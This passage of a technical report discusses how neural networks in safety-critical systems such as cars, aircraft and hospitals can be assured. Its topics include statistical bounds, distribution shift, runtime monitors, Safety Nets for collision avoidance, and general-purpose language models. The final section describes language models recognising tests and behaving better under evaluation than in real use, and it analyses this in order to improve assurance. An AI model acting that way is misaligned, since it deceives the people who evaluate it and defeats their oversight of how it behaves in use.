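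Bayesian methods usually need a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has good grounds for a prior that detailed, and one chosen for convenience can make a system look safer than it is. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) instead uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief about the failure rate, and the method finds the worst case compatible with it.

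Suppose the assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $q$, and the requirement is a higher rate, $p$. In the worst case, the true rate is exactly $q$ with probability $\theta$ and otherwise just above $p$, where clean tests are least likely to expose it. After $n$ trials without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-q)^n}{\theta(1-q)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

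For example, a system may be required to fail at most once in 10,000 trials. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000, about 8,300 trials without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement. The zero-failure rule would require 30,000. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, the method requires about 32,700 trials, so the prior evidence does not reduce the number of trials.

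The argument then depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues want to derive it from the work done before release, including data checks, training records and proofs of robustness. This approach is reasonable in principle, but nobody knows how much a proof about 10,000 test pictures should raise confidence in a claim about all future ones. The researchers acknowledge that the basic method assumes a frozen network in an unchanging environment. A later extension links beliefs about successive versions, so a good record for the old version counts partly towards the new one.

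### How can conditions change?

The joint probability of a picture $x$ and its right answer $y$ can be split in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

Researchers name kinds of distribution shift after the part that changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example for a pedestrian detector | Can the carmaker notice without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of picture is, $P(x)$ | Customers drive more at night | Usually, from brightness and time |
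| Label shift | How common each answer is, $P(y)$ | The cars enter a city with more people on foot | Often, from the number of detections |
| Concept shift | The right answer for the same picture, $P(y \mid x)$ | A new rule requires cars to treat people on scooters as pedestrians | No |
| New inputs | Pictures appear that had no chance of appearing before | A person in a carnival costume | Sometimes, with a detector for unfamiliar inputs |

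Under covariate shift, the carmaker can often correct its estimate by measuring the error separately for each condition and weighting each result by how common that condition is in use. Label shift can make a system's alarms less reliable even if the network recognises people as well as before. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes. If one scene in ten contains a pedestrian, 91% of its alarms are right. If only one in a hundred does, 49% are right, and drivers may learn to ignore them.

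Concept shift is the hardest to notice because the pictures can look the same as before. Real changes also rarely fit a single row of the table. For example, a carmaker that moves into a new country faces different streets, more or fewer pedestrians and different rules at once.

### What does a generalisation bound guarantee?

A generalisation bound limits the difference between a network's measured error and its true error. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies a standard bound to an aircraft system that detects "No Entry" signs during taxiing. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

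The network sees 12 pictures of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} m^i (1-m)^{12-i}$$

Here $m$ is the chance of a miss in a single picture. With $m = 0.124$, the result is almost exactly 2 in 10,000, so a network that misses the sign in one picture in eight can be good enough. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% in testing.

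The next step is to decide how large the test must be. Hoeffding's inequality states that for $n$ independent test pictures and a tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$P\left(|R - \hat{R}| > \varepsilon\right) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R$ is the true error and $\hat{R}$ the measured one. Pai chooses a tolerance of 0.012, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and allows one chance in 1,000 that the measurement is off by more. That takes 26,393 independent pictures. A network that passes then very probably has a true miss rate below 11.2%.

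This is a practical number of pictures, and the calculation starts from a safety requirement instead of an arbitrary accuracy target. But it treats the 12 pictures of a sign as independent, which Pai defends. If snow covers one sign in 1,000, the network will probably miss that sign in all 12 pictures. Snow alone would then cause five times as many failures as the safety assessment allows.

The bound also requires many more pictures when errors must be rare. With a tolerance of one in 100,000 instead of 0.012, it requires 38 billion. For very low error rates, the zero-failure rule requires far fewer.

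Pai also suggests using the formula to set the size of the training data, which is too optimistic. Training selects weights that do well on the training pictures, so the network's error on them is no longer a fair estimate of its error on new pictures. A simple correction multiplies the right-hand side by the number of networks that training could have produced. For a network with a million weights of 32 bits each, that is up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ networks, and the required number of pictures rises to 77 billion. Tighter bounds exist, but a separate test set avoids the problem.

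Even the bound for a separate test set holds only if the test pictures come from the same distribution as the pictures the system receives in use. If the 26,393 pictures all show dry airports, $R$ is the error at dry airports. Ten times as many pictures of the same dry airports would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't apply to airports in snow.

### Why can't old tests cover arbitrary new conditions?

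Suppose a network has to answer yes or no, and it has passed every test in daylight. Imagine two possible worlds that are identical in daylight. At night, the right answer to each picture in the second world is the opposite of the right answer in the first. The network produces the same test results in both worlds, and it also gives the same answers at night. Whatever it gets right at night in one world, it gets wrong in the other:

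$$R_{\text{night}}^{(1)} + R_{\text{night}}^{(2)} = 1$$

In at least one of the worlds, the network is wrong on half or more of the night pictures. The daylight tests can't establish which world is real, so no method that uses only those tests can guarantee an error rate below 50% at night.

We know the second world is absurd because people don't turn into lamp posts after dark, but that knowledge did not come from the tests. Any guarantee about new conditions needs an assumption that links them to the old ones.

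If the right answers stay the same and no kind of picture becomes more than $w$ times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most $w$ times the error rate in the test. In the earlier example of a detector tested mostly by day, the share of night scenes rose from 5% in the test to 50% on the road, so $w$ is 10. The measured miss rate was 1.95%, so the miss rate on the road could be at most 19.5%, and it was actually 10.5%. If the test had contained no night scenes, $w$ would be infinite and the formula would give no guarantee.

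### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the American software company Epic released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. This model and its successor both learned from past records, though neither is a neural network, and outside researchers have tested them in far more places than most medical neural networks.

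Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not about 63% of the time (an AUROC of 0.63). Epic's fact sheet had stated 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all patients, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports.

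Different patients explain only part of the gap. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. A developer can therefore report an honest test result that doesn't measure what the doctor needs to know. Performance also varied by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of this first model gave AUROCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83.

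Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It beat the first version everywhere, but the results still varied:

| Health system | AUROC | Score threshold that finds 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
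|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many more sepsis patients than it expected, because even a threshold of 14 misses 40% of them there. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan this limitation excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis, so the table overstates the share of all cases the model can find.

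The improvement suggests that better design and local adjustment help a great deal, but a local test is still necessary. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first.

### Do the data cover the intended conditions?

Before relying on test results, a developer can check whether the data include every condition in the operational design domain, but the data can rarely cover every combination of those conditions. With ten parameters, such as weather, road type and time of day, and five values for each, there are almost 10 million combinations.

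A common compromise is to cover every pair of values, such as rain with low sun. The ten parameters give 1,125 pairs, and every picture covers 45 of them, so 50 well-chosen pictures can include every pair twice. This shows only that the test set contains every pair. To show a miss rate below 1% for each pair, the zero-failure rule requires 300 pictures per pair without a miss, or at least 7,500 pictures if the developer balances the pairs perfectly. Even then, a failure that needs rain, low sun and a reflective jacket together could go undetected.

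It also has to be clear what the domain is. The German Aerospace Center found that developers lack guidance on defining it, and some of its researchers have proposed deriving it from recorded data. In the method of Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, each recorded condition $x_i$ is the centre of a region in which a value $\alpha_i$ falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. A new condition $x$ gets the combined value

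$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \left(1 - \alpha_i(x)\right)$$

If a new condition scores 0.6 for its closeness to one recording and 0.5 for another, the combined value is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The condition belongs to the domain if the combined value exceeds a threshold, which developers set by conformal calibration on held-back recordings. If a recorded condition lies outside the domain, the method shrinks the nearby regions until they exclude it.

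The method captures connections between parameters that a list of ranges would miss. If the recordings include fog and fast driving but never both together, a list of ranges would permit fast driving in fog, but the method would exclude it. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and an aviation example, and proved that the result doesn't depend on the order of the recordings, which helps an assessor reproduce it.

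The method can't find a parameter that nobody recorded, such as clothing. It can also lead to circular reasoning, because if developers derive the domain from their training data and then check that the data cover the domain, the check will nearly always succeed. An assessor should compare the derived domain with separate records of where customers will use the system. The network can also perform badly in conditions well inside the domain, because the method describes where the data are, not how accurate the network is.

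### Simulation and staged release

A simulator can produce situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

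The gap between simulation and reality limits what such results can prove. A real failure requires either a failure in the simulation or a disagreement between the simulation and reality, so

$$P(\text{real failure}) \leq P(\text{simulated failure}) + P(\text{disagreement})$$

Suppose a carmaker runs 1,000 scenes both in the simulator and on a track, and the outcomes always match. By the zero-failure rule, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 0.3% of such scenes. If the carmaker then simulates a million scenes without a collision, it can claim only that the real collision rate is below about 0.3%, not below three in a million. More simulation won't lower that limit. To lower it, the carmaker needs to compare the simulator with real tests in more scenes, drawn from the same mix it wants to simulate.

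Staged release collects evidence from real use while limiting harm. Zhao and colleagues describe systems that enter service under operating restrictions, which the operator relaxes as confidence grows. Waymo expanded roughly this way, opening its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

Small stages of deployment are safe partly because they involve little driving, but that also means they provide little evidence. A hundred cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year cover 5 million miles. Human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash over that distance, at the rate in Waymo's comparison. A year without such a crash therefore proves very little about serious crashes, so the operator has to rely on near misses and minor collisions. IIHS found different results by city, which is a reason to examine each new place separately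 before expanding further.

Gathering evidence on public roads also exposes people to risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that early release might help cars improve faster and save more lives overall, but that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. People crossing the street in the first city where the cars are released have not agreed to take part in the test, which is a good reason to start with slow speeds and mild conditions, even if that delays evidence about harder ones.

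### Monitoring for drift

Several regulators require monitoring after approval, but monitoring is useful only if it measures something that reveals a loss of performance. A developer can monitor the inputs, the network's outputs or the outcomes. Okunola notes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that indirect checks may miss changes that matter to patients, while direct checks need true answers that may not be readily available.

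Checking the pedestrian detector's answers costs money because people have to label the pictures. If the miss rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the carmaker needs about 800 labelled pedestrians to have a good chance of noticing. That many are easy to collect in ordinary traffic, but collecting 800 examples of people in wheelchairs on unlit roads could take years. The detector can therefore get much worse at detecting a small group without the carmaker noticing, while the overall miss rate hardly changes.

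Change can be slow or sudden. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm nationwide to estimate patients' health risks. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 and examined the change at the start of the pandemic separately. An annual audit might be enough for slow drift, but a sudden change can do most of its harm before the next audit. The study recommends regular audits, agreed limits on acceptable drift and immediate alerts to users.

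A successful system can also distort the evidence about its own performance. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) explains that doctors act on a warning and may prevent the outcome it predicted. Suppose software correctly warns about 100 patients, and early treatment spares 40 of them. The records then show 60 correct warnings and 40 false alarms, so the software looks less accurate the more it helps. Retraining it on those records would treat the 40 patients as if they had never been in danger.

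## Can a system be approved when its network cannot be proven correct?

A system can be safe even if nobody can prove that its network is, as long as something simpler limits what the network can do. Engineers then have to prove that the limits hold whatever the network outputs. This works well for flying a drone or avoiding other aircraft, because conventional software can recognise the danger or engineers know the right answers in advance. It works much less well for recognising pedestrians.

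### How runtime assurance works

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches an untrusted component and hands control to a trusted fallback before the system becomes unsafe. The idea doesn't depend on neural networks. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. *GURU* (2026) traces the pattern to the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001.

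The standards organisation ASTM set out the pattern in its standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which is written mainly for drones and surrounds the untrusted component with four trusted ones. Suppose a neural network flies a survey drone low over hills. An input manager checks the sensor data, for example by comparing the altimeter with the satellite position. A safety monitor uses the checked data to calculate the drone's height above the ground. While the drone is high enough, a switch passes the network's commands to the controls. If the drone gets too low, the monitor sets the switch to a recovery function, a simple autopilot that climbs. Once the drone is high enough again, the monitor can return control to the network.

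The monitor has to act well before the drone reaches its minimum height. If the drone is descending at speed $v$, the monitor and switch take time $t$ to react, and the autopilot accelerates upwards at $a$, the drone loses a further

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

before it stops descending. At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay and an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, that is 30 metres. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, it is 50 metres. A drone that must never fall below 20 metres would need a trigger at 50 metres in the first case and 70 in the second. ASTM therefore requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

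The designer also has to work out where the protection applies. If $D_M$ is the set of situations in which the monitor can detect danger, and $D_R$ the set in which the fallback can recover from it, the system is protected only in

$$D = D_M \cap D_R$$

and ASTM forbids its use anywhere else. Where the terrain map has a gap, the monitor doesn't work. In a downdraught stronger than the drone's engines, the fallback doesn't work.

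The standard's example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The untrusted component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious, and nobody has to prove that the pilot will always fly correctly. The argument would be much the same if a network replaced the pilot, and it would still hold after the network was retrained. ASTM expects developers to be able to upgrade the untrusted component after approval with fewer changes to the approval.

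However, a drone with a bad network and a good monitor is safe but useless, because it climbs away from the hills every few seconds. ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor component. It also asks them to keep false alarms acceptably rare and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

### Splitting the assurance level

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical way to divide the work. Developers build the monitor to level A, using simple technology that they can verify, and build the complex function only to level C. An accident requires the function to produce a dangerous output and the monitor to miss it. Suppose the network produces a dangerous output once in 10,000 flight hours and the monitor misses one in 100,000 of these outputs. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous output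 gets past the monitor once in a billion flight hours.

This split could keep a network within the draft aviation standard's level C cap even when its failure could otherwise be catastrophic. EASA may not agree, because it does not lower a network's level merely because the network is part of a larger system. A developer would at least have to show that the monitor doesn't share the network's weaknesses, such as relying on the same camera, which could get dirty.

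The split also works only if losing the function is tolerable, because the monitor can only reject the network's output. If the aircraft needs an output at all times, it also needs a backup. In conventional designs, the main channel may be at level A and the backup at level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest that developers could reverse this for a network, with the backup at level A. In the simplest version of that design, the main channel has to detect its own failures, and Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that learned perception systems can do so.

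*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) acknowledges that this approach places a heavy verification burden on the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback. Fenn and colleagues add that simple range checks may not catch every unsafe output, and that a more elaborate monitor is itself harder to verify. The approach is still worthwhile if these parts are easier to verify than the network. Checking that the drone is above 50 metres, for example, takes an altimeter and a map, and is easier than planning a good survey flight.

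### Replacing a table with networks

Collision avoidance allows a stricter kind of limit, because engineers have already calculated the right answers. To design ACAS X, they modelled how two aircraft might move from one second to the next and computed a score for each possible instruction, or advisory, in each situation. The scores balance the risk of collision against needless alarms. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in a table of these scores and gives the advisory with the best one. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, is already replacing the older system on commercial aircraft.

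ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also issue advisories to turn. Its table for turns takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. A current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

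Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can behave badly between the situations that anyone has tested. Katz and colleagues instead looked for mathematical proofs, using the verifier they introduced in *Reluplex* (2017). They checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | 45 | Held on 41, no answer in time on 4 |
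| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| For an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Held on all |
| Advice is consistent in a given region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder from the left (four properties) | 1 each | Held |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
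| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed |

The 35 failures were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The failure in the last row was a real departure from the table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to retrain that network. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, so even its successful proofs were not fully guaranteed.

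These properties concern single decisions, but a collision results from a sequence of them. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) traced every way an encounter could unfold and proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within set bounds. With looser bounds, some encounters became potentially unsafe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) worked backwards from collisions and showed that the early ACAS Xu networks were unsafe.

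One response is to correct a network's output whenever it would break a stated property. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) did this for all 45 networks, and each then satisfied whichever of the ten properties applied to it. But the ten properties leave most of the table's advice unchecked.

### Storing every mistake

A Safety Net covers all of it. Developers compare the network with the table at every point of the table's grid and store the correct advisory wherever the two differ. If $T(x)$ is the table's advisory in situation $x$, $N(x)$ the network's, and $E$ the set of grid points where they differ, the combined system gives

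$$S(x) = \begin{cases} T(x) & \text{if } x \in E \\ N(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At every grid point, $S(x) = T(x)$ for any network, so nobody has to prove anything about the weights. If a network is right in 970 of 1,000 situations, the system stores the other 30 answers. A network that was right in only 500 would be just as safe but would need 500 stored answers.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, is the most thorough study of the method so far. The team used two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They trained networks with 2 to 7 hidden layers and 25 to 200 neurons per layer, and repeated each training run five times. Three to five layers of about 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Training the networks only to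 pick the best advisory, without reproducing every score, also helped.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from a 4 GiB table | About 860 times | About 18 times |

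The last row is misleading because a table for the real ACAS X needs 4 GiB of memory, while the simplified systems cover far fewer situations. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues warn against reading their figures as the size of a real system.

A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the best advisory at each grid point. At one byte per point, that list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Both Safety Nets are larger than the data they replace because each correction is stored with its coordinates as well as its answer. A correction takes about 280 bytes in the team's VCAS software. A compact format would need 17 bytes, which the team estimates would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to 20 MiB. Even then, a Safety Net takes less memory than the plain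 list only if the network is wrong at fewer than about one point in 17. The study is convincing about correctness, but it has yet to show a memory saving on a table of realistic size.

### Grid points and whole regions

Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point. Suppose the table advises a strong left turn when the intruder is 3,000 or 4,000 feet away. A network could give the right answer at both distances and still output "clear of conflict" at 3,500 feet. Checking only the grid points would miss this error.

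Christensen and colleagues round each real situation to the nearest grid point before they consult the stored corrections or the network, so the network never receives an input that nobody has checked. But HCAS has a grid point only every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At 5,000 feet, this moves the intruder's assumed position by about 390 feet. For comparison, engineers count an encounter as a near collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The original systems interpolate between grid points, so the Safety Net's advice can differ from theirs.

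The earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu checks the network across whole regions. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) divides the situations into boxes with grid points at the corners. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network can only give advisories that the table gives at one or more corners. If the proof failed, the developers stored the table's entries for that box. This method covers the points between the corners, but it takes a lot of computation. The team fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft without vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes out of nearly 37 billion.

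Neither kind of Safety Net can be safer than its table, because even a perfect compression preserves the table's mistakes. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked 649 billion grid points in an early version of ACAS Xa. Assuming straight flight and a pilot who takes three seconds to react, they found that another advisory would have been safer at 2.3% of the points. Some of these were false alarms, because the model assumed that the pilot keeps following the first advisory, while the real system can correct itself later. Others led the developers to improve the design.

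### What the method does for EASA's objectives

Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net fully meets EASA's objective of limiting a network's error on new data. Every valid input rounds to one they have already checked, so the error relative to the table is zero. The same check supplies evidence for the objectives on testing against requirements, stability and robustness. A simple range check is enough to detect inputs outside the permitted ranges.

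The team also trained and tested its networks on the same data. That would normally be a serious mistake, but it is harmless here because the networks never have to handle anything new.

This argument is sound for the rounded inputs, although the mapping to the objectives is the researchers' own, not EASA's. The aircraft's computer may round numbers differently from the team's workstation, so the developers would have to repeat the whole check on the aircraft's computer, which is feasible for 36.5 million points.

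### When nobody has the right answers

Collins's cruise-altitude network could in principle use a Safety Net, because a conventional algorithm gives the right answer for any input. Developers of a pedestrian detector have no independent source of correct answers, and there are too many possible pictures to list, so they have to rely instead on a monitor that must detect when the network has missed someone.

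A monitor that recognises pedestrians better than the network would make the network unnecessary, so a useful monitor has to do an easier task. For example, it can use radar to check whether anything solid is in the car's path, without identifying it, and brake if the car is getting too close. Such a monitor would detect many pedestrians the network misses, including the one in the carnival costume.

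But answering the easier question isn't always enough. A child on the pavement isn't in the car's path yet, and a monitor that has to predict whether the child will step out must first identify it as a child. Radar also reflects off drain covers and bridges, and a car that brakes hard for them may be hit from behind. If the designers make the monitor less sensitive to avoid this, it will miss more people.

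*GURU* points out that a network's uncertainty estimates get worse under distribution shift, which is when the system most needs a monitor. Monitoring those estimates is therefore not an independent check on the network.

### Networks that fail together

Developers can also run several networks and take a majority vote. Suppose three networks each misread one sign in 100. If their mistakes are independent, at least two misread the same sign about 3 times in 10,000. Now suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of the mistakes have a cause that affects all three. If $p$ is the error rate of each network, the vote fails with a probability of about

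$$P \approx \beta p + 3\left((1-\beta)p\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 5\%$, this is nearly 8 in 10,000. Two more networks would reduce it only to about 5 in 10,000, because no number of votes can remove the shared part, $\beta p$.

Different networks can make the same mistakes, for example because they use the same camera, learn from labels by the same people, or come from developers who all forgot to collect pictures of wheelchairs. The nuclear industry has long experience of this problem with conventional software. According to *GURU*, the common failure that most worries the industry is a fault present in every identical copy of a program, and the established defence is to use programs designed differently. For perception, different sensors probably help more than different networks, since fog that blinds a camera hardly affects a radar.

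Different designs still only give developers reason to hope that the channels fail independently. To show that they do, developers have to count how often the channels fail together. By the zero-failure rule, ruling out a joint failure rate of one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a joint failure. That is far fewer than a billion trials, but still too many for rare conditions such as a wheelchair user on an unlit road.

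### When there is no safe fallback

A monitor is useful only if the system can do something safe after an alarm. A car can stop on a quiet country road, but stopping in the middle lane of a motorway creates a new danger. An aeroplane that loses sight of the runway can climb away and try again unless it is short of fuel. Jeannin and colleagues note that in collision avoidance, two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to keep them apart.

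The remedy is to keep the system out of situations from which the fallback can't recover. For example, a car that reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 20 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If its backup radar reliably detects a person only within 20 metres, the car has to stay below that speed wherever people may be on the road. To drive faster without relying on the camera network, the car needs a backup sensor with a longer range. An authority could test that sensor, the brakes and the speed limit on a track without examining the network.

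## Can general-purpose models meet the same conditions?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast collection of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Further training makes it follow instructions, so one model can draft a contract, explain a rash or write a program. If a developer also lets it run programs, search the web or send messages by itself, people call it an agent. It is reasonable to require robustness under uncertainty and evidence from real use for such systems, but the methods for showing either start from a stated task, which a general-purpose model doesn't have.

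Suppose an airline gives its mechanics a general-purpose model to answer maintenance questions, and a mechanic asks how tightly to fasten a bolt on the landing gear. The model could give the wrong figure, or the figure for another version of the aircraft. It could also leave out the warning to replace the bolt first, or cite a manual page that doesn't exist. Nobody can write a complete list of wrong answers, whereas a miss by the pedestrian detector was easy to define. The operational design domain also has hardly any boundary, because a mechanic can type anything, in any language, or paste in a document that no tester has seen.

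Several methods that work for narrower networks require things that are missing for general-purpose models. A Safety Net needs a table of right answers, and conformal prediction in its usual form needs a list of possible answers. A proof of local robustness needs a distance between inputs, but there is no agreed distance between two ways of asking a question. Wording can still matter a lot. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites British government research in which scores for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their prompts as questions.

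Agents add another problem because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps they take. If a job takes 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 60% of such jobs without a mistake. Agents can catch and correct some of their own mistakes, but a correction can come too late, for example after an aircraft has left with the wrong bolt.

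### How often do models guess?

A car that has little basis for an answer can slow down. The equivalent for a language model is to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models do this with a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The company calls its main measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

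$$h = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

Correct answers don't count toward this rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, but they are not the most accurate models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore be wrong on about 12% of all questions, which is more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

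A model can have a low rate without knowing much. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the results page, at 8%.

The mechanic needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong, and the rate doesn't measure that either. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers, guesses wrongly on 4% of the remaining questions and declines the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, it gives 300 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so about 9% of its answers are wrong even though the rate is 4%.

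The test has other limits as a basis for approval. It covers knowledge stored in the model, while an airline would probably connect the model to its manuals. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, so the results don't estimate how often models get ordinary questions wrong. Results depend on how much computation a model may use per answer, so an approval would have to name that setting as well as the model. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right at its highest setting and 77% two settings lower, and Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% applies to its medium setting.

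Still, the test shows that developers can make a capable model decline most questions it can't answer. The results don't seem to come from memorised questions, since 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions. Nobody has a comparable figure for landing-gear bolts, so the airline would have to measure that itself.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, argues that something similar can emerge in a language model during training, without anyone building it in. The model's output depends on signs of a test, nobody discloses this, and the results are better in the test than in use. This requires no intention to deceive, because the signs of a test are part of the input and training can make the output depend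 on them.

Unlike in ordinary distribution shift, the task itself can be identical in the test and in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the difference in how often a behaviour occurs:

$$\text{ED} = P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{use}}$$

In their example, a model acts deceptively in 5% of test runs, and the limit is 10%. If ED is $-20$ percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in use. An average over both settings can't show this difference. If the two settings are weighted equally, a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use has the same average as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

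More tests don't help much either. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. But if a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 trials are evidence of how it behaves in use, and they rule out only rates above 1%. If it recognises every test, the trials put no limit on its failure rate in use.

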